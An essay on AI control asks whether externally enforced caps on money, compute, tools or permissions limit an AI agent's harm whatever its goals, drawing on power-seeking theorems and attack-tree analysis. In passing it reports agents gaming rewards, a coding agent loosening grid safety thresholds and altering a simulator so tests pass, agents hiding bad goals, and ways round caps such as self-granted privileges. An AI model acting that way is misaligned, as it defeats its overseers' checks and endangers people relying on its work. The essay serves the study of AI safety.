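# Whether limits on resources bound an AI agent's impact whatever its goals

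## What is the argument for capping an agent's resources?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal with little step-by-step direction from people. It may browse the web, write and run code, send messages or spend money. The people who deploy agents usually limit their resources, for example by capping their spending, withholding some passwords or stopping them after an hour. Many of these limits exist to control costs. In AI safety, proponents of resource caps hope they will limit the harm an agent can do even when nobody knows what it is trying to achieve.

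Suppose an office manager gives a purchasing agent a prepaid card with €5,000 on it and asks it to keep the supply cupboard stocked for a year. The agent's objective is whatever its choices actually aim at, which may or may not be a stocked cupboard. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given anything it might observe. A resource is anything the agent can hold or use up that lets it do more. The agent's resources include the €5,000, the computing time it runs on, the supplier accounts it can log in to and the price lists it has read. Its impact is the difference, on a stated measure, between what happens with the agent running and what would have happened without it. Here the measure is the money that leaves the company's account.

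A cap is a limit on a measured resource that something outside the agent enforces, whether or not the agent is disposed to respect it. The bank enforces the €5,000 cap on the agent's card by refusing payments once the card is empty, so the agent's impact on the chosen measure cannot exceed that amount. This is true whether the agent aims to fill a cupboard, earn commission for one favoured supplier, or buy as many staples as possible, so nobody has to find out which goal it has.

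The general argument runs as follows.

1. Acting on the world takes resources.
2. The agent has only a fixed amount of them.
3. The agent cannot get more.
4. Therefore the agent's impact has a limit, whatever the agent wants.

The argument's ambitious claim is that the limit holds whatever the agent wants. A policy is feasible if the agent's resources permit it, even if the agent would never choose it. The first three premises shrink the set of feasible policies, and the agent's objective only determines which policy it chooses from that set. So if no feasible policy has an impact above a certain level, the agent's impact can't exceed that level, whatever its objective. A clever agent may be more likely to find the worst feasible policy, but it can't choose one that its resources don't permit.

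To be valid, the argument needs a further premise, that each unit of resource can produce only a limited amount of impact. This holds automatically in the office example because euros measure both the resource and the impact. It may not hold if impact is measured differently. For example, if the agent spends €4 on the wrong fuse and the server room burns down, the damage far exceeds €4.

### Four kinds of cap

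People use the word "cap" for several different limits. For the purchasing agent they look like this:

- A holding cap limits how much the agent has at any one moment: the card never carries more than €500, though the manager may top it up.
- A total budget limits how much the agent may use over its whole run, with no refills: €5,000, and then the card is dead.
- A rate limit restricts use per unit of time: at most €100 a day.
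- An acquisition ban forbids the agent to obtain resources beyond those its owner gave it: it may not open a credit line or resell the office's toner for cash.

These limits can allow very different amounts of total spending. A limit of €100 a day allows €36,500 over a year, more than seven times the total budget. A holding cap with unlimited top-ups does not limit total spending through the card. A total budget on the card does not limit the overall spending of an agent that can earn money elsewhere, so the argument needs its third premise as well as its second.

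### Why leave the agent's goals out of it?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), divided methods for controlling an advanced AI into two groups. As the EA Forum's wiki summarises them, capability control methods restrict what the AI can do, and motivation selection methods restrict what it wants to do. Motivation selection requires someone to specify a good goal and then check that the system has it.

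Both steps have gone wrong in small systems, and Thorstad (2026) collects several cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one, researchers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded an agent for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was correctly rewarded for opening chests with keys, but it also acquired the goal of collecting keys, which served it well enough in training. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Checking a system for such goals is hard, because people can read little from its inner workings and a system with a bad goal may have reason to hide it. Thorstad doubts that these failures scale up to catastrophe, for reasons discussed below, but the owner of a capped agent would not have to settle that question first.

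The owner also cannot infer from an agent's competence that its goals are good. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. The thesis is about which combinations are possible and gives no estimate of how likely a bad one is.

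Unlike a penalty for spending, a cap on spending is the same constraint whatever the agent's goals. The cap is c ≤ B, where c is the number of euros the agent spends and B is its budget. Under a penalty, the agent maximises V − λc, where V is the value it places on the results and λ is the weight of the penalty, so it spends another euro whenever that euro adds more than λ to V. However large the designers make λ, there is some V for which emptying the account is worth it. The designers also have to get the penalty into the agent's objective and keep it there, which brings back the problem of specification and checking that the cap was supposed to avoid. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accordingly treats a penalty on impact as a hybrid of limitation and alignment, since a successful one would make the AI not want to carry out larger plans.

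### Where the idea comes from

The concern with resources in particular goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to improve themselves would show four natural drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he disputed the idea that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have "unless explicitly counteracted".

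Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading, because most people have a good reason to file their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He restated the idea in terms of reasons, as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one of the standard examples. Bostrom argued that an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals may therefore still predict some of what it will do, and that the more intelligent the agent is, the more likely it is to recognise the reasons it has.

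If the danger comes from something that agents with very different goals have in common, a cap is the right sort of remedy because it ignores goals. But the thesis also implies that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to make the third premise false, so that is where the cap will come under strain.

Bostrom's 2014 book offered four capability control methods, which *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists with page references. Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays. Tripwires shut it down if a test finds that it has crossed some line. Stunting limits its abilities or its information, and this is the nearest ancestor of the resource cap. (Incentive methods, despite the family name, do depend on what the AI wants: a reward has no hold on a system that is indifferent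 to it.)

Bostrom questioned whether anyone could stunt an AI by the right amount, enough to keep it from improving itself out of its makers' control but not so much as to make it useless. He also worried that a strong AI might infer a great deal from the little information it can see. *Superintelligence 13* adds that stunting one system does not stop somebody else from building an unstunted one, so the method may do little more than delay the problem. The guide then concedes that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could help bring about a more stable situation. According to a chapter summary published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Bostrom held that people must put any such method in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, since they may be unable to constrain it afterwards.

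The engineer K. Eric Drexler was more hopeful about limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or route planning, rather than one agent with open-ended aims. He relied on two distinct mechanisms.

The first operates at the boundary of a system. A system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and it cannot pass that information to other components, even if they communicate in ways that are hard to interpret. Drexler accepted that a system can infer some of what it isn't given, but he argued that no system could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contains no language. This addresses Bostrom's second doubt but doesn't settle it, because Drexler's example has an enormous gap between what the system has and what it would need, and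 most real gaps are smaller. A purchasing agent with a year of invoices, for example, could probably work out a good deal about the company's finances.

The second mechanism is pressure to use fewer resources. Drexler wrote that competitive systems must deliver results "in bounded times and with bounded resources", so developers who optimise for a bounded task and penalise resource use will remove abilities that the task does not need, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for a load of passengers. This pressure acts during development, through the criterion by which developers select a system, and is not a cap in the sense defined above. It also removes only abilities that are both irrelevant and resource-intensive, so an unwanted ability that uses almost no resources may survive. Drexler did not claim that such measures were sufficient, and he conceded that the same services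 could make it easier for somebody to build the open-ended agents he hoped to avoid.

The idea of a limited AGI is associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) A system that only ever has to complete jobs of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Arbital's entry on the idea sums up the approach as "don't run the search", meaning that it is better for the system never to look for a dangerous plan than to look for one and, one hopes, reject it. The entry lists two obstacles. The first is that becoming more effective is useful at so many points that designers would have to suppress the tendency in many places. The second is that a general system does not have separate modules for, say, thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so nobody can turn one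 ability up and the other down.

The idea returned in 2025 as "Bounded AI", a proposal to limit a system along many dimensions of ability at once so that it lands in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough in some field to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. Where the bound is uncertain, its proponents also want people to be able to interrupt the system before its effects become unacceptable. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a system that already fits. They exclude fields with large, poorly understood downside risks, such as the automation of AI safety research as a whole. They call it a conjecture that the zone exists and that a system can stay in it, so Bostrom's question about the right dose remains largely open. The proposal also limits abilities, which nobody can measure as precisely as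 money. A cap on money or computing time is cruder but much easier to enforce.

### Do agents seek resources by default?

Philosophers have recently reopened the question of whether the convergence thesis is true. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis for agents whose basic desires are random. He doubts that power is a convergent goal, but accepts that some others are.

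Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. A position confers more power when it makes a wider set of lotteries available. Tarsney draws the agent's preferences at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that a second offers, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. He suggests that money, energy and computing power could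 widen an agent's options in this way, although he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

But most real choices close some options as they open others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 while the others stay at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers A, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts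 most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and possibly rather little about agents in a crowded world where grabbing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. If that is right, an effective cap might not only block an agent's attempts to gain power but also put the agent in a situation where the general case for expecting such attempts is weaker.

Thorstad objects on different grounds. An agent may not pursue everything that would help it reach its goals, and the claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which shows that most ways of shuffling rewards among an agent's possible states favour keeping options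 open and so avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would enter the network and stay there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or sensible agents would see through the trick and counting shuffles is weak evidence of how agents behave.

That objection seems right about the theorem, but Thorstad's evidence about actual systems is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent with tools and a long task would do. The two philosophers also disagree less than they first appear to, since Tarsney leaves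 open whether the goals of real agents will be anything like random, and Thorstad does not deny that power is useful.

The argument for a cap holds whether or not agents seek resources by default, because none of its premises depends on an agent's goals. If agents do seek resources by default, the cap has to withstand agents that test it for weaknesses. If Thorstad is right, few agents will ever test it, and its drawback is the useful work it prevents. The dispute therefore affects how strong the enforcement needs to be and how much usefulness is worth giving up for it. A cap has some benefit on either view because it also limits mistakes. If a purchasing agent that doesn't seek resources misreads a quantity and orders ten thousand staplers, the cap blocks the payment.

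## Under what assumptions does a cap bound impact for every goal?

Proving that a cap bounds impact for every goal requires a model in which an agent's resources determine what it can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built one in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to examine Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals will gather resources. The same model can show what an agent with few resources cannot do.

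### A world of regions and resources

The model's universe has a fixed number of regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent takes one action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a set of resources. Before acting, it divides as many of them as it likes among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. For the purchasing agent, the regions might be the supply cupboard, the supplier's warehouse and the server room. It could order from the warehouse only by allocating a supplier login and some euros to it. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one option.

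Actions also change what the agent holds. Each region has a resource transition rule that determines what the agent gets back after acting there, which may be less than it put in, more, or something different. Unallocated resources carry over to the next step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resource" broadly enough to include technology, because owning a machine may let the agent swap one set of resources for another.

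A strategy lists every action and allocation from the first step to the last. It is feasible if the agent never allocates anything it doesn't have and never takes an action that its allocation doesn't allow. The agent places a value on the final state of each region, adds up these values, and picks a feasible strategy with the highest total.

Now suppose the agent is indifferent to one of the regions, so that nothing that happens there affects its total. The theorems in the 2016 paper show when it still won't leave that region alone. They concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a course of action in a region that uses up nothing permanently and at some point yields a new resource. The term is meant to cover things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

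The first theorem covers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. An agent indifferent to the region loses nothing by taking it, so at least one optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region. Another optimal strategy may leave the region alone, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent will take them. The second theorem also assumes that the new resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal strategy then includes taking resources from the region. The third extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region, provided that it values the improvement elsewhere more than any possible change in the region.

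The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how thorough such an agent can be. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it gives no weight to the 1s in one region. If that region has 100 cells and the other regions contain at least 100 zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns at least 99 of the 100 cells.

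Tarsney objects that the model assumes separate regions and particular rules for how resources grow, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, includes the result in a group of theorems, many of which he thinks face the same five challenges. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no sharp boundaries between regions, that their agent is outside the world it acts on, and that no practical program could always find the best strategy.

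The last concession matters a good deal for predicting that agents will take resources, but much less for a cap, because a cap limits the strategies an agent can carry out, however well or badly it chooses among them.

### Why a smaller budget cannot raise the ceiling

Let B be the agent's budget and Π(B) the set of policies that are feasible with it. Let I(π) be the impact of policy π on some stated measure. The worst impact the budget permits, W(B), is the largest value of I(π) for any π in Π(B). (If there are infinitely many policies there may be no largest value, and W(B) is then the lowest number that none of them exceeds.) The central proposition is:

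If B ≤ B′, then W(B) ≤ W(B′).

The first step of the proof is to show that every policy feasible with a smaller budget B is also feasible with a larger budget B′. Suppose two copies of the universe start in the same state, and one agent has B while the other has B′, which is B plus some extra. Let the second agent copy everything the first does and leave the extra unallocated. It has enough resources for the first action because it has everything the first agent has. Since the starting states and actions are the same, both universes move to the same next state and both agents get the same resources back. The second agent also still has the extra, because unallocated resources carry over. It therefore has enough for the second action, and by the same reasoning for every later one. So Π(B), the set of policies feasible with B, is a subset of Π(B′).

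The second step is that the largest number in a set can't be smaller than the largest number in part of that set. Every impact possible under B is also possible under B′, so the maximum under B′ is at least as high.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the same inequality for value rather than impact: adding feasible policies cannot lower the best value an agent could attain. They require that the environment, the objective and the history stay fixed, and that the old options remain available at no extra cost. They point out that, in practice, acquiring resources may take time or provoke a response from others.

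The proof about impact needs a similar condition, that having extra resources and not using them changes nothing. This could fail if a fuller account attracted a thief who would have ignored an emptier one. The agent with the fuller account could then copy every action of the other agent and still end up in a different world. This is probably a minor worry for a small prepaid card, but the condition is an assumption about the world that the proof can't establish.

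The proof doesn't use the agent's goal, so the ceiling W(B) applies to whichever feasible policy the agent follows. In the 2016 model, the agent follows the policy it values most. The inequality would still hold if the agent had no goal and picked a feasible policy at random, or if someone who had stolen its password picked one for it.

But the proposition bounds only the largest impact an agent could have, so a particular agent may do more harm after its owner lowers its budget. Suppose the purchasing agent has €30 left, needs to replace a fuse, and buys the right one for €25. If the manager had cut its budget to €10, it could not have afforded that fuse, and it might have bought the wrong one for €4 and burned down the server room. This does not contradict the proposition, because buying the €4 fuse was already a feasible policy when the agent had €30.

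### When the ceiling is already too high

Lowering the budget B cannot raise the worst-case impact W(B), but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will reduce W(B). If the cheapest feasible catastrophe costs €4, cutting the budget from €4,000 to €400 still allows a catastrophe. The bound at €400 is valid but useless, because it is too high to rule a catastrophe out.

Security researchers calculate this kind of ceiling for human attackers. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) calculate the greatest damage an attacker can do with a given budget. An attack tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of an attacker's possible steps disable which parts of a system. Each step has a cost, and each step or disabled part may have a damage value.

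Their example is a factory, with damage in thousands of dollars. A cyberattack costs 1 and stops production, which does 200 of damage. Forcing a door costs 2 and does 10. Placing a bomb costs 3 and does nothing unless the attacker has also forced the door, but the two together destroy the production robot and stop production, for total damage of 310. The most damage an attacker can do is therefore 200 with a budget of 1 or 2, 210 with a budget of 3 or 4, and 310 with a budget of 5 or more. Cutting the budget by four-fifths, from 5 to 1, reduces the worst damage by only about a third. To keep the damage below 200, the factory's owner would have to hold the attacker's budget below 1, where no attack is possible.

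A smaller budget permits fewer policies, but no general law determines how much, if at all, this reduces the damage an agent can do. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga prove that attack trees can represent any pattern of damage in which doing nothing does no damage and adding a step never reduces it. Damage may rise steadily with each step, or stay at zero until the last step and then jump to its maximum.

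Calculating the ceiling can also be difficult. The two researchers prove that deciding whether a given budget is enough for a given amount of damage is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. The problem resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. For diagrams that are true trees, though, their method cut some calculations from several hours to less than a tenth of a second. Drawing the diagram is probably harder for the analyst, because the calculation covers only the steps somebody has thought to include, and a list of what an AI agent could do with a browser and €5,000 will probably leave something out.

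The same problem arises when an agent might run a dangerous program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that even if such an agent is capped, a guardrail must still decide whether a program behaves like one known to be dangerous. The cap does not stop a dangerous program that is short enough and uses few enough resources to run under it.

### A cap as a threshold

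To illustrate the jump, suppose each ordinary act uses 1 unit of the agent's budget and does 1 unit of harm, and the agent can repeat such acts as often as its budget allows. One other act uses 10 units and does 1,000 units of harm, and the agent can perform it only once.

With a budget of 9, the agent can do at most 9 units of harm, by performing nine ordinary acts, but with a budget of 10 it can do 1,000. Raising the cap by about 11% therefore makes the worst case more than a hundred times worse, while lowering it from 9 to 8 prevents only one more unit of harm. Most of the cap's protection comes from keeping the budget below 10, and its exact level otherwise matters little.

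Someone who set the cap by experiment could easily miss this. Tests with budgets from 1 to 9 would show harm rising by exactly one unit with each unit of budget, and a straight line through the results would predict 10 units of harm for a budget of 10. More tests in this range wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those budgets are all too small for the dangerous act.

A more direct way to set the cap is to decide how much harm is tolerable, find the policy that needs the fewest resources to exceed that limit, and set the cap below what it needs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga study the problem of finding the attack that does a given amount of damage with the fewest resources. In the invented case, if up to 9 units of harm are tolerable, the least demanding policy that does more needs 10 units of resources, so the cap can be 9. The method relies on somebody having already found that policy.

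### Impact at most gain times budget

An owner may not be able to list every policy and its cost but may still have some idea of how much impact one unit of budget can buy. A stronger claim than the monotonicity proposition turns that knowledge into a number:

impact ≤ gain × budget.

The gain, k, is the largest impact obtainable per unit of the capped resource. Let c(π) be the amount of the resource that policy π uses. By the definition of gain, the policy's impact I(π) ≤ k × c(π) for every policy that uses any of the resource. If the policy can't use more than the budget B, then c(π) ≤ B, so I(π) ≤ k × B. Like the monotonicity proposition, this bound holds for every goal.

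In the invented case, the gain is 100 because the act that uses 10 units of the resource does 1,000 units of harm. The table compares the actual ceiling with the one the formula gives.

| Budget | Worst harm the budget permits | Gain × budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 9 | 9 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,010 | 2,000 |

The formula never underestimates the maximum impact, but at a budget of 9 its figure is a hundred times too high. It also wrongly implies that the maximum impact is proportional to the budget. Halving the budget from 20 to 10 halves the formula's bound, but the actual maximum only falls from 1,010 to 1,000. An owner who knows only the gain can use the formula to get a safe upper bound, but may reject a harmless budget as a result.

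The formula depends on four conditions.

1. The budget counts everything the agent uses.
2. Nothing comes in from outside.
3. The gain is finite, and the owner knows it.
4. Something outside the agent enforces the cap.

The first condition rules out acts that use none of the budget but still have an impact on the chosen measure. If the purchasing agent can email every supplier in the country without spending any money, its emails have no finite impact per euro. The formula then doesn't hold, and a cap in euros doesn't limit the trouble the emails cause.

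The second condition fails in the Bit Universe. If the agent starts with no energy, its starting budget is zero and the formula allows no impact. Yet the agent can burn 100 cells in the region it ignores and use the energy to change 100 zeros to ones elsewhere. A holding cap of one unit of energy would not prevent this, because the agent could burn one cell, use the energy, and burn the next, which would only take longer. A total budget of 10 units, counting all the energy the agent ever uses, whatever its source, would stop the changes after the tenth. But the agent could still burn cells, since burning uses no energy. To meet the first condition, the budget would also have to count each burn against the total.

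A small leak can greatly increase the worst possible harm when the cap is just below a threshold. In the invented case, one unit from outside raises the budget from 9 to 10 and the worst harm from 9 to 1,000. The formula is still correct if its budget includes everything that comes in, but the owner has to know the total.

The gain in the third condition must be finite in a model with a finite number of policies that each use some of the budget. Knowing the gain is much harder, because the owner needs an upper limit on the impact of a unit under the best use that anyone or anything could find, including uses no person has thought of yet. The average impact per euro in past runs does not provide this limit, and the tests with budgets below 10 showed that the highest impact so far does not either. How large the gain can be for real resources is partly an empirical question.

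The fourth condition determines which policies belong in Π(B). Sienicki and Sienicki require the definition of feasibility to include hard constraints, and it must also account for ways around them. If the purchasing agent can persuade the bank to raise its limit, doing so and spending the money is a feasible policy, even if the manager's written rules forbid it. The proposition would still be true of the agent's real options, but a manager who left this policy out would have calculated the ceiling for a smaller set. There are formal proofs that a cap holds, but they too rest on assumptions about the system that enforces it.

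The following questions test each of these four conditions. The monotonicity proposition requires weaker assumptions, because it applies to whatever set of policies each budget actually allows. It can still hold if there is a hidden supplier or the gain is enormous, but it doesn't give the owner a number to rely on.

### What an agent can do and what it is likely to do

The theorems about indifferent agents and the proposition about caps use the same model. The theorems concern which strategies are best for an agent with a certain kind of goal, while the proposition concerns the most harmful strategy available, even if no agent that anyone is likely to build would choose it. So W(B) = 1,000 does not mean that the expected harm is 1,000, or that harm on that scale is likely.

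In a second version of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga's factory example, each step may fail. The cyberattack succeeds with probability 0.2, so an attacker with a budget of 1 does 40 of damage on average, but the worst case is still 200. An owner who could absorb a loss of 40 but not one of 200 would need to consider the worst case.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, propose a limit on AI systems based on average results. They study an agent that maximises a proxy, an imperfect measure of what its designer wants. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to cause a disaster, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A highly capable agent rewarded for reducing the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective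 shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the software still passed its tests.

If both agents had the same permissions, they would have the same feasible policies and the same worst case, since a random agent could in principle stumble on the same sequence of changes. They would differ in how likely they were to choose it. A cap on permissions that ruled out that sequence would protect the grid from either agent. Under a cap that didn't, either agent could still carry it out.

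Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Their constrained agent chooses only among the policies that do best on average for an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings, and tilts its choice somewhat towards those that score higher on the proxy. If some of these policies may turn out better than others, there is a proxy and a strength of tilt with which the agent does better on average than one that knows nothing. This holds however little information the proxy carries about what the designer wants, as long as it may carry some. The result is encouraging for limits on capability, because the limited agent is useful as well as less dangerous. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and tilt exist, and because the average is taken over all the surroundings and preferences that the model allows for, the result could still be terrible in one of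 them.

Predictions about whether agents will seek resources are also claims about likely behaviour. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post about theorems of this kind, gives up on proving that an agent simply heads for the states with the most resources, because the agent's best course depends on where it starts. In a related criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorem, Thorstad argues that an agent whose actual values favour shutdown acts on those values, no matter how many reshuffled versions of them would favour something else. If these criticisms are right, we know less than some people thought about which policy an agent will choose, but the criticisms do not change which policies its budget permits.

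An owner can therefore ignore the agent's goals only if the worst feasible policy is acceptable to the owner. In the invented case, a cap of 9 meets this condition. With a cap of 10, the agent can choose the act that does 1,000 units of harm, and the owner has to know something about its goals to judge how likely it is to do so.

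## Which quantities count as resources, and can influence be measured?

The formula impact ≤ gain × budget is useful only if somebody can count the budget. Euros are easy to count, but the purchasing agent also has passwords, knowledge of the company's suppliers and perhaps the office staff's trust. A cap on euros alone leaves these other resources uncapped.

### What makes a resource countable

A resource is easy to cap if it has four properties. It has a unit, so the owner can write the cap as a number. Its amounts add up, so 5 units in the morning and 5 in the afternoon make 10 for the day. The agent uses it up, so whatever goes into one act is not available for the next. Finally, every use passes through a checkpoint that the agent can't avoid, where something outside the agent can count it and refuse it. Security engineers call this last property complete mediation.

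The table applies these tests to nine candidates. Run tokens are the pieces of text, often a few letters long, that a language model reads and writes while it works. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as a search engine or a payment service.

| Resource | Unit | Adds up? | Used up? | Where an outsider can count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tokens | Token | Yes | Yes | The server that runs the model |
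| Processor time | Second on a given chip | Yes, on one type of chip | Yes | The operating system or cloud provider |
| Money | Euro | Yes | Yes | The bank |
| Energy | Kilowatt-hour | Yes | Yes | The electricity meter |
| Tool calls | Call | The calls do, their effects may not | Only against a quota | The program that forwards the calls |
| Permissions | None | No | No | The access check at each use |
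| Information | Bit | No | No | Only where it enters or leaves |
| Reputation | At best a rating | No | No | Nowhere reliable |
| Trust | None | No | No | Nowhere |

Tokens, processor time, money and energy count as measurable resources, with some caveats. A new chip can do far more in a second than an old one, so a cap on processor time has to specify the chip. An electricity meter for a whole building doesn't measure the agent's machine separately from everything else that uses power there.

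Tool calls can be counted exactly, but the count may be a poor measure of an agent's influence. One call may look up the price of staples, and the next may run a program that sends ten thousand emails. A single call's effect has no obvious limit unless the owner restricts what each call can do.

Reputation and trust fail nearly every test. A supplier may rate the agent 4.8 out of 5, but that rating can't be meaningfully added to a 4.5 from someone else. The agent can rely on its reputation when it asks for credit without using that reputation up, and paying on time improves it. Trust matters because it leads people to help the agent, but it consists of what those people think, so the owner can't put a checkpoint on it.

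### A limit on the wrong total

Even for money, which passes all four tests, a limit has to apply to the right total. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, worked on a desk that was supposed to profit from small price differences by buying one security and selling a nearly identical one. The two sides of such a trade largely cancel, so the bank limited the desk's net exposure, its purchases minus its sales, to €125 million. Kerviel made real bets on share indices in one direction and entered fictitious trades in the other, so his net exposure looked small. By 18 January 2008, his real position had reached about €49 billion, nearly 400 times the limit for the whole desk.

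The bank sold off the position over the next three trading days and announced a net loss of €4.9 billion. It said the position had lost about €6.4 billion, which it offset with roughly €1.5 billion that Kerviel's hidden bets had earned in 2007. In 2010 a Paris court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2016 the court of appeal in Versailles cut this to €1 million because failings in the bank's controls had contributed to the loss.

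Suppose a trader buys €30 billion of futures and records €30 billion of invented sales. The recorded net exposure is zero, but the gross exposure, purchases plus sales, is €60 billion. An invented trade can reduce net exposure but always increases gross exposure, so Kerviel's method would have run into a limit on gross exposure. However, such a limit also counts real hedges, which reduce risk, so setting it low might stop a good deal of a bank's ordinary business.

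An office manager could make the same mistake by capping an agent's payments minus expected refunds. The agent could then keep spending by recording refunds that never arrive. The cap should apply to a total that the agent can't reduce by anything it writes.

### Why information is hard to cap

Information can be measured in bits, but the number of bits in a message is a poor guide to what the message lets an agent do. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits and can open a bank account, while a supplier's illustrated catalogue may contain a hundred million bits and help only with choosing office supplies. Nor can we find the value of several messages together by adding up their separate values. A second copy of a price list adds nothing for an agent that has the first, and the two halves of a password are far more useful together than apart.

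The larger difficulty is that the agent doesn't use information up. It can log in a thousand times with the same password, give the password to another program, and still have it. The owner can record when the agent opens the password file, but not when it later uses what it read. A budget of bits therefore limits the information that comes in from outside, but not what the agent works out for itself.

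The owner also can't take information back, but can sometimes make it worthless, as a bank does when it issues a new PIN to replace a stolen one.

### Tools, permissions and authority

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat tools as part of a wider class of resources called affordances, the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that an AI system has, such as a connection to an email server. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in some way. To post on a social media site, for example, a system needs both access to the site and permission to post there, and it can have either without the other.

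They advise giving a system only the affordances its task requires, considering every action each affordance makes possible, and then using permissions to narrow those actions. They focus on these outside conditions because researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, and at what level. The reason for capping resources without first establishing an agent's goals is similar. They concede that the restrictions make a system less useful, and that more advanced systems may persuade people to loosen them.

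Counting affordances or permissions would be misleading. Stix and colleagues point out that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate itself more resources or raise its own privileges, so one affordance may bring many others. Permissions also combine. An agent that can both read the payroll and send emails can publish everybody's salary, but it could do little harm with the payroll if it couldn't send anything out, or with email if it knew nothing confidential.

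The owner can still compare some sets of permissions without a unit. The monotonicity proposition applies whenever one set contains the other, so taking away the agent's permission to send emails can't raise the worst case. The proposition doesn't rank payroll access against email access, because neither contains the other. The formula with the gain can't rank them either, because it requires a number that permissions don't have.

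A list of an agent's permissions also omits what it can cause through others. Mark Miller, a computer scientist, made the distinction between permission and authority central to his 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*. A program's permissions are what it may do directly, such as write to a particular file. Its authority is everything it can cause, including effects it produces through other programs that have their own permissions.

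Suppose the purchasing agent has no permission to make payments over €500, but may send invoices to an accounts program, which pays any invoice with a valid order number. If the agent can also issue order numbers, it has the authority to pay out €50,000. If the accounts department starts checking that goods have arrived, the agent's authority shrinks while its permissions stay the same.

An agent's permissions are easy to list, but its authority determines how much harm it can do. Nobody can work out that authority without knowing how other programs and people will respond to the agent. Some researchers have therefore asked whether they could measure influence itself.

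### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the signals going in, and its later sensor readings are the signals coming out. Its empowerment in state s is the capacity of that channel:

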